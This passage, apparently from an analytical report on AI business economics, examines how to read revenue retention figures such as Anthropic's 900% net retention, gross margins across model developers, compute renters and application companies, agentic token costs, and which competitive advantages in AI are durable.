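Investors who survey companies ask them to report their own retention. These surveys can reach firms that no payment database covers, but companies with poor retention have less reason to reply, and each respondent uses its own definition. Billing software providers can avoid differing definitions by applying one formula to every client's invoices. But their clients are often small companies, and a firm with a few hundred large contracts may not use billing software.

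Card payments show customer retention from the buyer's side. Brex, whose spending data Fortune preferred to companies' own claims, can see whether a business that stopped paying one AI supplier started paying another. Card data works best for small, regular purchases, because businesses usually pay for large contracts by bank transfer. A business that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud pays Amazon, not Anthropic. About half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud partners, so card data alone would give a poor picture of its retention. A customer that moves from a card to a negotiated contract can also look as if it has left when its spending has grown.

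For consumer products, app stores and the firms that manage app subscriptions have good renewal records, but these omit people who subscribe on a website, as many users of AI assistants do. Cheap first months also make early renewal figures look strong, and yearly plans show no lost subscribers until the twelfth month.

Comparisons with ordinary software need the same care. Bessemer found that its "supernovas" had unreliable customers in a small, hand-picked sample, but there are good reasons to expect the pattern more widely. Consumers and small teams often pay by the month, and PitchBook notes that consumer-heavy AI businesses rely on customers' habits, while business suppliers can rely on contracts. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work between them as new releases change which is better at a task. Such a customer may never leave either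 supplier but can still halve its spending with one of them in a month.

Much of the gap probably has more to do with price and contract length than with AI itself. Ordinary software sold for $20 a month also loses customers quickly. It is therefore more useful to compare Firm A with other monthly subscriptions and Firm B with other annual business contracts.

### Anthropic's 140% and 900%

In June 2026, before Anthropic had published any accounts, PitchBook estimated the company's net revenue retention at 140%, which it called conservative, with an upper bound of 170%. At 140%, revenue would grow 40% a year from existing customers alone. PitchBook's analyst, Harrison Rolfes, said in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that the revenue "looks repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

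PitchBook was concerned that the 140% estimate of Anthropic's revenue retention might be too high. If Google and Amazon supplied more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, the estimate would partly reflect partnership terms. PitchBook also worried about the use of gross revenue, which includes the partners' cut and so hides changes in it. For example, if a customer pays $100 in both years while the partner's cut rises from $16 to $20, retention on gross revenue is 100%. Anthropic's own share falls from $84 to $80, so retention on that share is about 95%.

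The filing showed net retention of about 900%, so PitchBook's doubts were in the wrong direction. PitchBook could have suspected this from its own revenue figures, which put Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May. At 140% net retention, December's customers would take a full year to reach $12.6 billion. Customers who joined after December would therefore have had to supply at least $34 billion of the $47 billion within five months of signing up. That is possible, but it is much easier to believe that existing customers had multiplied their spending.

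The German article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) explains the 900% as existing customers paying nine times what they paid a year ago. This explanation matches the standard formula but doesn't specify which customers Anthropic includes or over what period it adds up their spending. Either choice could change the result a great deal.

Anthropic's revenue allows a rough check. Based on Sacra's figures, it was $35.3 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. It was about $2.7 billion in the twelve months before that, including the $197 million that *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives for the last quarter of 2024. Revenue therefore rose about thirteenfold. If the 900% covers all customers and compares these two years, earlier customers paid about $24.7 billion of the latest total and new ones paid the other $10.6 billion. Those amounts are plausible, so the figures are consistent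 with the broadest definition, but they don't prove that Anthropic used it.

If the 900% comes from comparing whole years, part of it reflects customers who joined partway through the first year. A customer that joined on 1 July 2025 and paid $10,000 every month would have paid $30,000 in the year to September 2025 and $120,000 in the next, giving net retention of 400% with no change in its monthly bill. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast during 2025, so many customers must have joined late in the first period. Comparing one month with the same month a year later would remove this effect.

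Which customers a company counts could matter even more. If it counts only those who are large today, it leaves out everyone who shrank or left. In the example of the ten customers who each began at $1 million, counting only the one that grew would raise net retention from 130% to 800%.

In *Anthropic's IPO*, Lorica (2026) attributes the 900% net retention to customers who started small and expanded. The timing of Anthropic's products supports this. Claude Code, its coding agent, first appeared as a preview in February 2025, and Cowork, its agent for office work, in January 2026. A business that spent $20,000 trying out Claude Code in 2025 and $180,000 using it regularly a year later would have net retention of exactly 900%. Its spending is unlikely to grow that fast again, because it has already moved from trial to regular use.

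The average also covers very different kinds of customer. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September, and together they supplied 74% of revenue, or about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, about $230 a year each, which is close to the price of Claude's $20 monthly plan. Many of these smaller customers probably behave like Firm A's subscribers, but they could leave at Firm A's rate and barely affect net retention. Net retention is gross retention plus increased spending by existing customers, and gross retention contributes at most 100 of the 900 percentage points. The filing's figure is therefore consistent with a gross retention of either 95% or 40%.

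The 900% figure is useless as a forecast. If all of Anthropic's customers multiplied their spending by nine every year, they would be paying it about $230 trillion a year by September 2030. Cape Fear Advisors quote Anthropic's own estimate that the world's knowledge work was worth a little over $40 trillion in 2025.

Net retention will also be slow to show any deterioration if Anthropic calculates it on whole years. Suppose its customers kept paying what they paid in the third quarter of 2026 and the company won no new business. Revenue for the next twelve months would be $67.8 billion, against $35.3 billion for the previous twelve, and net retention would still be 192%. A reader would have to look at quarterly revenue to see that growth had ended a year earlier.

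Contracts secure little of this spending, so whether it lasts to 2030 depends more on customers' other reasons for staying. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September produced more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Customers have evidently stayed with the company while abandoning its older models, so their loyalty has depended on a steady supply of new ones. According to Sacra, Spellbook, the legal start-up whose founder attacked contracted ARR, shifted much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing product for lawyers.

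Lorica doubts that the growth in coding will be repeated in other work. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies may write more of it, but a faster way to process insurance claims does not create more claims. Spending on other work is still low. Users of Claude's business plan who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average, according to figures from the filing reported by Rijo. Anthropic's supporters can read that as room to grow, and Cowork has been adopted faster than Claude Code was at the same stage. But the low spending is equally good evidence that most office workers have not yet found much they would pay Claude to do.

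The history is also very short. Cape Fear Advisors tried to project next year's revenue from the quarters in the original filing. Every growth rate it measured gave at least $193 billion, but assuming the third quarter's slowdown would continue gave about $82 billion. In a year, the comparison will start from $35 billion of revenue, much of it from customers past the trial stage, and Anthropic's retention will be a far better guide to how long customers stay.

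## Gross margin in different kinds of AI company

A customer who stays until 2030 adds to a company's losses if serving them costs more than they pay. The usual test compares revenue with cost of revenue, the direct cost of delivering what customers bought. For an application company, that cost is mostly payments to model developers, plus hosting, card fees and customer support.

Gross profit = revenue − cost of revenue

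Gross margin = gross profit ÷ revenue

Gross profit has to cover research, sales, rent and every other cost. Over a year at today's $100 million of revenue, the three invented firms have very different amounts of it:

| Firm | Gross margin | Cost of revenue | Gross profit | Largest direct cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, monthly subscriptions | 25% | $75 million | $25 million | Fees to model developers |
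| B, annual business contracts | 60% | $40 million | $60 million | Fees to model developers |
| C, training data | 35% | $65 million | $35 million | Pay for the people who produce the data |

If each firm had 150 other employees costing $200,000 apiece, or $30 million in total, Firm A would already be $5 million short, Firm C would have $5 million left, and Firm B would have $30 million left.

### Costs that companies treat differently

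Companies have some freedom to decide which costs are direct, and a private company can ignore accounting rules when it quotes a margin to the press. For a model developer with a free product, one of the largest decisions is whether to count computing for free users as a direct cost.

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, pieced together OpenAI's 2025 finances from press reports for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had about $13.1 billion in revenue and spent about $8.8 billion on inference, which gives a gross margin of 33%. About $4.5 billion of the inference spending went to serving paying users. Excluding the cost of serving free users raises the margin to 66%.

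This probably explains a much higher figure that circulated at the time. SaaStr, a website for founders of business-software companies, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's "compute margin" rose from 35% in January 2024 to about 70% in October 2025. The 70% is much closer to the 66% for paying users than to the 33% for all users, though a reader could easily mistake it for a gross margin close to that of ordinary software.

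The cost of serving free users can arguably be counted as marketing, because many ChatGPT subscribers start as free users, but this only moves the cost to another line of the accounts. If OpenAI stopped serving free users, it would save about $4 billion a year but lose its main source of new subscribers, so a forecast to 2030 has to include that cost on one line or the other.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue raises a similar problem. Sevilla and colleagues put it at about 20%, which neither company has confirmed. They leave it out of cost of revenue because they see it as a way of dividing profits between the two companies, though they concede that usual American accounting would include it. The table adds one cost at a time to show how much each one changes the margin.

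| Costs subtracted from OpenAI's 2025 revenue | Total cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference for all users | $8.8 billion | 33% |
| The above and Microsoft's share of revenue | $11.4 billion | 13% |
| The above and research and development | $26.4 billion | −102% |

The estimates fit what has since emerged of OpenAI's audited accounts, which Cape Fear Advisors treats as reported rather than filed. Those accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion, of which about $7.6 billion went to sales, administration and other expenses.

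The last row is not a gross margin in the normal sense. Companies usually record model training as research, because its cost does not rise with each new customer. But customers keep moving to newer models, and GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only about four months in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's products earned around $2 billion of gross profit in that time, while the company had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. Some of that research will have helped later models too, so the comparison understates GPT-5's profitability.

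Anthropic's customers move to new models just as quickly, so at least some training is a recurring cost of keeping them. It still makes sense to leave training out of gross margin, so that model developers can be compared with other companies, and then to check whether gross profit covers the training needed to keep current customers. Outsiders can rarely tell precisely, because developers do not separate that training from the training meant to win new business.

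Companies that own their chips have to decide how long the chips will last. A compute-rental company might buy $600 million of servers, rent them out for $250 million a year, and pay $60 million a year for power and buildings. It spreads the $600 million over the years it expects to use the servers, as a yearly charge called depreciation. Over six years, the charge is $100 million a year and the gross margin is 36%. Over four years the margin is 16%, and over three it is −4%. The company's cash is the same in every case. A company that chooses six years is predicting that customers will still pay well to rent a five-year-old chip when newer ones are available.

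Some companies also leave depreciation out of cost of revenue. CoreWeave's prospectus of March 2025 reports 2024 revenue of $1.92 billion and cost of revenue of $493 million, a gross margin of 74%. But CoreWeave put most of the depreciation on its servers in a separate line called technology and infrastructure, which came to $961 million. Subtracting that line too lowers the margin to 24%. The line also includes the cost of some engineering staff, so the best estimate is a little above 24%.

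For data suppliers, the accounting choice that affects gross margin most is how to record workers' pay. Suppose Firm C bills laboratories $100 million, pays $60 million to the people who write and check the data, and spends $5 million on running its platform. If it records the full $100 million as revenue, its gross margin is 35%. If it acts as an agent for the workers and records only what it keeps, its revenue is $40 million and its gross margin is 88%. Gross profit is $35 million either way, so it is a safer basis for comparing data suppliers.

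### Margins by type of company

The figures below use different definitions and mostly describe 2024 and 2025, so they support only broad comparisons.

| Type of company | Gross margin | Period | Costs subtracted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 60–80% | Typical range | Mainly hosting and support | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Application companies and other start-ups growing fastest | About 25% | 2025 study | Mainly computing and model fees | Bessemer, relayed by SaaStr |
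| Start-ups growing more steadily | About 60% | 2025 study | Mainly computing and model fees | Bessemer, relayed by SaaStr |
| Model developer: OpenAI | 33% | 2025 | Inference for paying and free users | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Model developer: Anthropic | About 40% | 2025, projected | Anthropic's own definition | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Compute rental: CoreWeave | 74% | 2024 | Cost of revenue as reported | CoreWeave's prospectus |
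| Compute rental: CoreWeave | 24% | 2024 | The above plus technology and infrastructure | CoreWeave's prospectus |

Ordinary software has high gross margins because serving one more customer costs very little, whereas an AI product uses computing for every request. According to SaaStr, some software companies that used to earn 85% margins now accept 60% to 70% after adding AI features, so the standard by which investors judge AI companies is falling.

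Bessemer's average gross margins for "supernovas" and "shooting stars" come from only 20 start-ups, so one or two companies could move either average by several points. Many supernovas had negative margins, so their 25% average covers a wide range. If 40% of supernovas had margins of −20%, the rest would have to average 55%, close to the shooting stars' average. An investor therefore can't infer much about a company's margin from very fast growth alone.

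A developer's gross margin can change enormously in a year. SaaStr puts Anthropic's for 2024 between −94% and −109%, meaning the company spent about $2 for every $1 it earned. It also cites a company projection of 50% for 2025, while Sevilla and colleagues cite one of about 40% made in mid-December of that year. OpenAI's margin fell from about 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 by Sevilla and colleagues' figures, while its compute margin was rising. The most likely explanation is that free use grew faster than revenue.

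An inference provider's margin depends mostly on how busy its chips are. Customers pay for each token, a word or fragment of a word, that a model reads or writes. A provider might rent a server for $20 an hour and be able to sell $50 of tokens an hour from it at full load. If the server is busy 80% of the time, the provider earns $40 an hour, a margin of 50%. At 50% load the margin is 20%, and at 40% load it is zero.

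Margin also depends on price. If a rival cuts prices by a fifth and the provider has to match the cut, its margin at 80% load falls from 50% to 38%. Such cuts are a constant threat because rivals can run the same open-weight models, so providers try to sell something extra. Fireworks, for instance, offers the open-weight model Kimi K3 on computers in the United States and keeps none of the customer's data, according to Sacra. When judging a provider, it helps to know how full its servers are and how much of its revenue comes from customers who pay for such extras.

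### Anthropic's $9.9 billion of computing

Anthropic's filing does not settle what a model developer's gross margin is. It reports $9.863 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of revenue. Sacra warns against treating the remaining 42% as gross margin, because the expense includes more than the cost of answering customers' requests. Developers also use computing to train new models and run experiments.

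Staff costs cause the opposite problem. Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Pay for customer support staff belongs in cost of revenue, but most other pay does not. The cloud partners' cut also belongs in cost of revenue, since Anthropic reports partner sales gross. At 2025 rates, that cut would be about 8% of revenue. The next table leaves out support staff pay and assumes that Anthropic records the partners' cut outside the computing line.

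| Share of Q3 computing that served customers | Margin after that computing | Margin after the partners' cut as well |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42% | 34% |
| 70% | 59% | 51% |
| 40% | 77% | 69% |

Gross margins range from those of Bessemer's fast growers to those of ordinary software companies, and the $9.9 billion figure doesn't show where in that range Anthropic belongs. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, published the day after the filing appeared, puts the margin higher, at 85%. Only 45% of first-half revenue was left after all computing costs, so an 85% margin must exclude most of those costs or cover only part of the business. For 85% to be the margin on all first-half revenue, no more than $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion in computing costs could have come from serving customers.

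The computing expense is more useful as a trend. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $1.163 billion and computing expense of $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025, so Anthropic was spending twice its revenue on computing. The ratios Sacra reports imply that computing took about 72% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 48% in the second, before the rise to 58% in the third.

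Anthropic blames that rise mainly on $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which it says costs "significantly more" than capacity bought for several years. At the second quarter's share of revenue, computing would have cost about $8.15 billion, or $1.7 billion less. The short-term purchases would explain the whole difference if Anthropic paid about 50% more than the long-term price for them. That is plausible, but price cuts also played a part. Nolan reports that Anthropic lost $600 million to cuts and discounts, and adding that back to revenue would lower computing's third-quarter share to 56%.

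If costly short-term purchases are the main cause, the share should fall as Anthropic's own dedicated data centres open. Dina reports that TechCrunch also expected this and said the dip in margins was more likely a blip. The fourth-quarter accounts will not show whether this is right if the new centres are not yet running.

Anthropic's operating margin, which reflects every operating cost including training, is a firmer figure. It was −3% in the third quarter. Leaving out about $2 billion of donation-matching charges raises it to about 8%, and also leaving out $1.1 billion of share-based pay gives the company's adjusted figure of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. On the adjusted measure, customers already pay enough to cover the present level of training. Few private AI companies with revenue growing this fast could show the same.

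### Why cheaper tokens may not make tasks cheaper

For an application company that buys its models, the direct cost of a piece of work is easy to write down:

Cost per task = tokens used × price per token

Token prices have fallen quickly, but tasks have grown longer. A chatbot answers a question in one step, while an agent, such as a coding tool that fixes bugs, works in many steps. At each step, the model normally reads everything that has happened so far.

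The cost therefore rises faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, the model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 10,000 at the second and 100,000 at the twentieth. The total is 1.05 million tokens over 20 steps and 4.1 million over 40, so doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the tokens read.

According to Sacra, Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens read for its Opus 5.5 model, so the 20-step task costs $4.20 before any charge for what the model writes. If the price halved and the agent took on a 40-step task, the application company would pay $8.20, nearly twice as much.

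SaaStr claims that the number of tokens per task has grown between 10 and 100 times since December 2023. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wrote in the second half of 2025 that the price of a model of a given quality had fallen between 10 and 100 times in 18 months. These ranges are too wide to show whether the cost per task has risen or fallen, since together they allow for anything from a 90% fall to a tenfold rise.

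Competition pushes companies towards longer tasks and better models. One company in SaaStr's investment fund had $100 million of ARR and expected to spend another $6 million on inference over a year to stay ahead of its rivals. That would cut its gross margin by six percentage points if revenue did not rise. The price declines a16z describes are steepest for older models, but many customers, especially programmers, want the newest ones.

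Newer models can still make the same work cheaper. Anthropic estimates that Opus 5.5 cut its customers' cost per task by about 40%. This estimate is more recent than SaaStr's claims and concerns a leading model rather than an old one. Application companies gain from such a cut if their customers do the same tasks as before. If customers give the agent harder work at no extra charge, most of the saving goes to the customers.

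### How companies raise a low margin

Caching is often the simplest remedy. The developer stores text that the model has already read and charges less when the model uses it again. In the 40-step task, only 200,000 of the 4.1 million tokens are new. If the normal price is $4 per million tokens and reused text costs a tenth of that, the cost of reading drops from $16.40 to $2.36. A company can make that saving only once, though, so a margin that has risen because of caching may not keep rising.

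Choosing the model for each task, known as routing, can save as much. A company that sends 70% of its work to a model costing a fifth as much pays 44% of its former bill. Some of the cheaper model's attempts will fail, and if a fifth of them have to run again on the expensive model, the company pays 58%. That would cut Firm A's cost of revenue from $75 million to about $44 million and raise its margin from 25% to 56%, provided that customers do not notice a drop in quality and that model fees make up nearly all of the cost.

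Usage limits work because costs often vary widely between users. A hypothetical Firm A charges $20 a month. Of every 100 subscribers, 95 cost it $8 each and five cost it $148 each, so the average cost is $15 and the gross margin is 25%. If Firm A capped the heavy users at $50 of computing and half of them left, it would lose 2.5% of its revenue and its margin would rise to about 55%. a16z says that developers typically lose little revenue when they limit the top 5% of users, but gives no figures for any company. The heaviest users may also be the people who persuade their employers to buy the product, so losing them could reduce business sales later.

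GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had the same problem on a larger scale. According to SaaStr, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was losing an average of about $20 a month on each $10 subscriber in early 2023, and some heavy users cost it $80 a month. By mid-2025 GitHub had replaced unlimited use with a fixed allowance. Most start-ups could not have afforded to wait two years to make that change, as Microsoft did.

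A company can also train its own model, as the coding tool Cursor did in October 2025 with Composer. Several months earlier, one investment firm estimated that Cursor was paying Anthropic about $650 million a year on revenue of about $500 million, a gross margin of −30%. SaaStr also cites an analysis that projects Cursor's gross margin will rise from 74% to 85% by 2027. The −30% and 74% figures can't both be correct for the same period and the same definition of gross margin.

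The low estimate is doubtful. SaaStr reports that Cursor's monthly Amazon cloud bill rose from $6.2 million to $12.6 million, but even the higher bill comes to only about $150 million a year, so most of the supposed $650 million would have had to reach Anthropic by another route. The 74% margin is doubtful too. Cursor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025, and at that margin its cost of revenue would have been $260 million, which means it fell 60% from the earlier estimate while revenue doubled.

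Cursor's cash burn gives a rough lower limit on its gross margin. At a margin of −30%, Cursor would lose $25 million a month on revenue of $1 billion a year, before paying any staff. SaaStr reports "single-digit monthly cash burn" in December, presumably in millions of dollars. If so, the margin was probably well above −30% by then, though customers paying in advance could have made cash burn lower than losses.

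Even a real improvement in Cursor's gross margin might not mean that the company spends less overall. Fees to Anthropic count as cost of revenue, whereas the cost of training Composer counts as research. Moving work from Anthropic's models to Composer therefore raises gross margin even if total spending stays the same. Cursor has lowered its research spending by starting from other companies' models, and Sacra reports that Composer 2.5 builds on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. An investor should subtract research and development spending from gross profit and compare the results before and after the change.

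Replit offers a cleaner test because SaaStr gives its gross margin at two dates, −14% at the start of 2025 and 36% late in the year. Its cost of serving customers fell from $1.14 to $0.64 per dollar of revenue, partly because Replit changed its pricing. It used to charge a flat 25 cents for each coding task. It now charges according to the effort involved, up to $2 for a complex task, so longer tasks bring in more revenue as well as costing more to run.

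Replit also hosts the websites its customers build, and SaaStr's estimate of a margin over 80% on that business is too high. SaaStr compares a hosting cost of about $4 a month per customer with the $25 price of a plan, but that price also includes $25 of AI credits, so Replit makes much less than $21 from a customer who uses them all. Replit's recovery to 36% is still evidence that a very fast-growing company can turn a negative gross margin positive within a year, though 36% remains well below the margins of Bessemer's steadier group.

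### Does a low early margin predict failure?

Critics of low-margin AI companies argue that selling below cost, or barely above it, attracts customers who come for the low price. When investors stop subsidizing that price, the company has to raise it, and the customers leave. The critics say falling token prices won't prevent this, because competition will force the company to use the newest models on ever longer tasks.

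a16z replies that a margin at one moment is a poor guide to a company's future. It would look instead at how many free users start to pay, how many individuals bring the product into a business, and whether each cohort keeps spending. On its account, cheap individual plans are a way of finding business customers, who pay more and cost less relative to what they pay. a16z invests in application companies and has an interest in this conclusion. It does concede that low margins are sometimes fatal, and that investors should value companies with persistently low ones accordingly.

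A company can repair its margin, as Replit did. The average margin can also hide large differences between types of customer. If individuals supply 80% of a company's revenue at a 10% margin, and businesses supply 20% at 60%, the company's margin is 20%. If those proportions were reversed, it would be 50%, without any fall in the cost of computing. An investor can check this by asking for margins by type of customer.

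a16z's historical argument is weaker. It points to Amazon, Netflix, Uber and DoorDash, all of which critics once attacked for their low margins. They are the companies that survived, and a list of survivors cannot show how many companies with similar margins failed. Uber is also an awkward example for anyone who cares about rescues. Sevilla and colleagues note that it accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. It lasted because investors kept paying, and a smaller company might not find such investors.

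The dispute is about whether customers would stay at a price that covers the cost of serving them. Cohort retention data cannot settle this while the price is still too low. If a company charges $20 for something that costs it $25 to provide, and 95% of customers renew, we learn only that those customers will pay $20. Good retention after a price rise is much stronger evidence and would satisfy both sides.

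Firm A shows why neither margin nor retention is enough alone. A new subscriber paying $1 a year brings in a twelfth of a dollar in the first month. If the firm loses a share *c* of its revenue each month, that subscriber's expected payments add up to 1 ÷ 12*c*. With a gross margin of *m*, the firm keeps:

Gross profit from $1 of new annualised revenue = *m* ÷ 12*c*

Firm A has a gross margin of 25% and loses 6% of its recurring revenue each month, so each new dollar of annual revenue brings in a total of 35 cents in gross profit. The firm spends $1 on advertising to win that dollar, so it loses 65 cents. Raising the margin to 60% would increase the gross profit to 83 cents, still less than the advertising cost. If it kept losing revenue at the same rate, Firm A would need a 72% margin to break even on advertising. It could also break even by keeping its 25% margin and cutting the monthly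 revenue loss to about 2%, or by raising its margin to 45% and cutting the loss to 3.75%.

Firm A must spend $72 million a year on advertising to replace the subscribers who leave, but its gross profit is only $25 million. Investors have to supply the other $47 million, plus the whole cost of staff and research, to keep revenue level. Firm B keeps 92% of its revenue each year at a margin of 60%, so $1 of new annual revenue brings in about $2.13 of gross profit over four years. It could spend $2 to win each new dollar of annual revenue and still recover the money by the end of 2030.

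Firm A could test its customers by raising its price from $20 to $37.50. If costs per subscriber stayed the same, its margin would reach 60%, and it could lose 47% of its subscribers and still have $100 million of revenue. If it lost more than that, its revenue would fall below today's, though its gross profit might still be far higher. The firm would also have to watch how quickly the remaining subscribers left, because if 6% left each month, even the higher margin would not cover the cost of replacing them.

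## Telling a durable advantage from accumulated traction

If Firm A's subscribers accepted a price of $37.50, that would show they valued the product, but not whether they would stay if a rival offered much the same thing for $25. Traction, meaning the customers, usage and revenue a company has gathered so far, reflects the choices buyers had at the time. Anyone forecasting to 2030 also has to explain what will stop rivals from winning those customers.

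### A benefit and a barrier

Hamilton Helmer, a strategy adviser and investor, offers a widely used test in *7 Powers* (2016). He says a lasting advantage needs both a benefit and a barrier. The benefit improves a company's cash flow by letting it charge more, spend less or invest less than its rivals. The barrier prevents capable, determined rivals from getting the same benefit.

Young AI companies often have a benefit but no barrier to stop rivals from copying it. Caching made the 40-step coding task far cheaper, but a rival that buys the same model can start caching within days. A company can also have a barrier without much benefit. For example, it might own the only complete set of a town's parking records, which no rival can copy but few customers would pay for.

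An early lead is easy to mistake for a durable advantage because it keeps a company ahead for a while. *Forget the Moat*, by the venture firm Heavybit, contrasts two early leads. OpenAI was far ahead when it launched ChatGPT, but Anthropic and others soon caught up. Google also began with a better product, but it used visitors' clicks to improve its search results, so its lead grew as more people used it. Microsoft later spent heavily on search and won little of the market.

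### Seven possible advantages

AI companies usually claim some mix of scale, switching costs, network effects, data, brand, distribution and know-how as advantages. Helmer's list includes most of these, sometimes under different names, but it omits distribution, which matters a great deal in AI.

A company has scale economies if its cost per unit falls as its volume rises. Model developers have them because they train a model once and sell it many times. If training costs $5 billion a year, it uses 10% of a developer's revenue when that revenue is $50 billion, and all of it when revenue is $5 billion. According to Goodbooks' summary of *7 Powers*, the barrier to competitors is the prohibitive cost of gaining market share. Here, the smaller developer would have to lose money for years to catch up.

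That barrier shrinks if training becomes cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives a reported computing cost of $5.6 million for the base model behind R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek made, and an estimated $79 million for GPT-4. The DeepSeek figure leaves out earlier research, and analysts later doubted it. To test a claim of scale, an investor should compare the company's unit costs with a smaller rival's at the same date. A fall in the company's own costs over time is weak evidence of an advantage, because chips and software improve for everyone. Application companies that buy models from others gain little from scale beyond a volume discount, which any large rival can also negotiate.

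Switching costs are what a customer loses by moving to another supplier. In AI, these include past conversations, connections to the customer's other software, and prompts tailored to one model. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), customers still have to write adapters because providers use different formats for calling tools, and memory stored with a provider is costly to move. Shared standards for connecting models to tools reduce these costs.

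The size of a switching cost limits how much extra a company can charge:

Largest yearly premium = cost of moving ÷ years the customer plans ahead

Suppose a client pays Firm B $500,000 a year, would have to spend $300,000 to switch to a rival, and plans four years ahead. Firm B can charge up to $75,000 a year more than an equally good rival, or 15% of the client's bill, before the client would save money by switching.

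A high renewal rate is only partial evidence of a switching cost, because some customers renew without considering alternatives. Of the 50 clients that Firm B had a year ago, 46 stayed. If only six of the 50 had a serious offer from a rival, including the four that left, then only two of those six stayed. The other 44 renewals are not evidence of a switching cost, because those clients had no serious offer to turn down.

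Network effects make a product more valuable to each user as other people join. A messaging service has them, since it is useless without anyone to write to. Someone who drafts letters alone with a chat assistant would not notice if half of its other users left. Fast growth by word of mouth looks the same on a chart as growth from network effects, and Edison Group's *Seven strategic powers* warns that apparent network effects may be only an early lead. In interviews collected in *Lessons from Hamilton Helmer*, Helmer says the effect counts only if it makes a material economic difference. Good evidence of a network effect would be that, at companies of the same size, users with many colleagues on the product stay longer than similar users with few.

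Kartik Hosanagar, a Wharton professor, argues that a store of private data gives only a brief lead because general models improve too fast. His alternative, according to a Knowledge at Wharton article produced partly with AI and then edited, is a "flywheel" in which each use of the product generates a signal that improves it. Software development suits this best because code can be tested automatically. Heavybit was surprised by how few companies had built such a loop. A company that claims to have one should be able to train the same model with and without its customers' data, show that buyers prefer the version trained with that data, and get the same result a year later with newer models.

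Even a company with a working flywheel may lose some of its advantage through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of the company's model. Taboga reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accusations remain contested, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into its Kimi K3 model.

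Taboga suggests that copying a model works less well for long tasks. If a copy has a 1% chance of straying from the original's path at each step, it strays at least once in 18% of 20-step tasks and 87% of 200-step tasks. The original learned during training how to recover from its own mistakes, but the copy doesn't learn this from the original's answers. Copies can still score well on benchmarks, and Taboga regards the lasting value of private usage data as an open question.

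In Helmer's sense, brand means that customers pay more for an identical product because of the seller's history. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of AI chat assistants in late 2025. The 100 respondents who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5, while the 39 who had tried another assistant first rated it 2.82. The paper suggests that people become attached to the first tool they use, but people who seek out several tools may also be harder to please. Either way, satisfaction ratings don't show whether customers would pay more. A better test is whether people who cannot tell two products apart in a blind trial still pay more for one of them.

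Business customers may pay for trust in a more practical sense. As Taboga points out, banks, hospitals and public bodies need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable, and a downloaded model file provides neither. These requirements protect established suppliers from newcomers but hardly at all from each other.

Distribution is a route to customers that a company controls, such as an operating system or a sales force that already sells to large companies. The sign of this advantage is that a company wins new customers more cheaply than its rivals year after year. Firm A spends $1 on advertising for each $1 of new annualised revenue, which isn't evidence of this advantage because anyone else can buy the same advertisements. A launch video that millions of people watch also brings in customers cheaply, but only once.

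Distribution doesn't guarantee success. GitHub had the attention of millions of programmers and early access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. The newsletter Aspiring for Intelligence recounts how GitHub still lost its lead in AI coding to Cursor, Cognition and Anthropic's Claude Code after outages, management changes and slow product development.

Know-how becomes a durable advantage when it is part of a company's routines rather than held by a few people. Edison Group gives the example of Toyota, whose manufacturing methods took rivals decades to approach. Firm C might claim that it can find 500 qualified chemists and check their work within a fortnight. If a rival could do the same a year after hiring Firm C's head of operations, the know-how was that person's rather than the company's. Google bought this portable kind of know-how when it hired Windsurf's leaders. No AI start-up has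 existed long enough to show that its know-how is as hard to copy as Toyota's.

### Who profits when rivals can copy the invention

In 1986 the economist David Teece argued that inventors often fail to profit from inventions that are easy to copy, because the profit tends to go to whoever owns the other things needed to sell them, such as factories, service networks and sales channels. He called these complementary assets. For AI they include computing capacity, private data, customer relationships and the ability to sign contracts that a bank will accept.

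*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) applies this idea to generative AI. It examines whether developers can control the knowledge their innovations produce, and whether newcomers need infrastructure and skills that established firms can ration. According to MIT Sloan's summary, *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace*, the researchers conclude that tight control of those assets will probably leave a few large firms in charge. In their view, this could be avoided by policies that give newcomers shared access to the assets, or by a "rogue" technology giant that backs open models to weaken the others.

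Open models have since spread widely but earned little of the money. In *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, Tech Policy Press cites a Mozilla report which found that open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the revenue. Teece's theory predicts this gap, but the same gap would appear if customers gave open models mainly the least valuable work.

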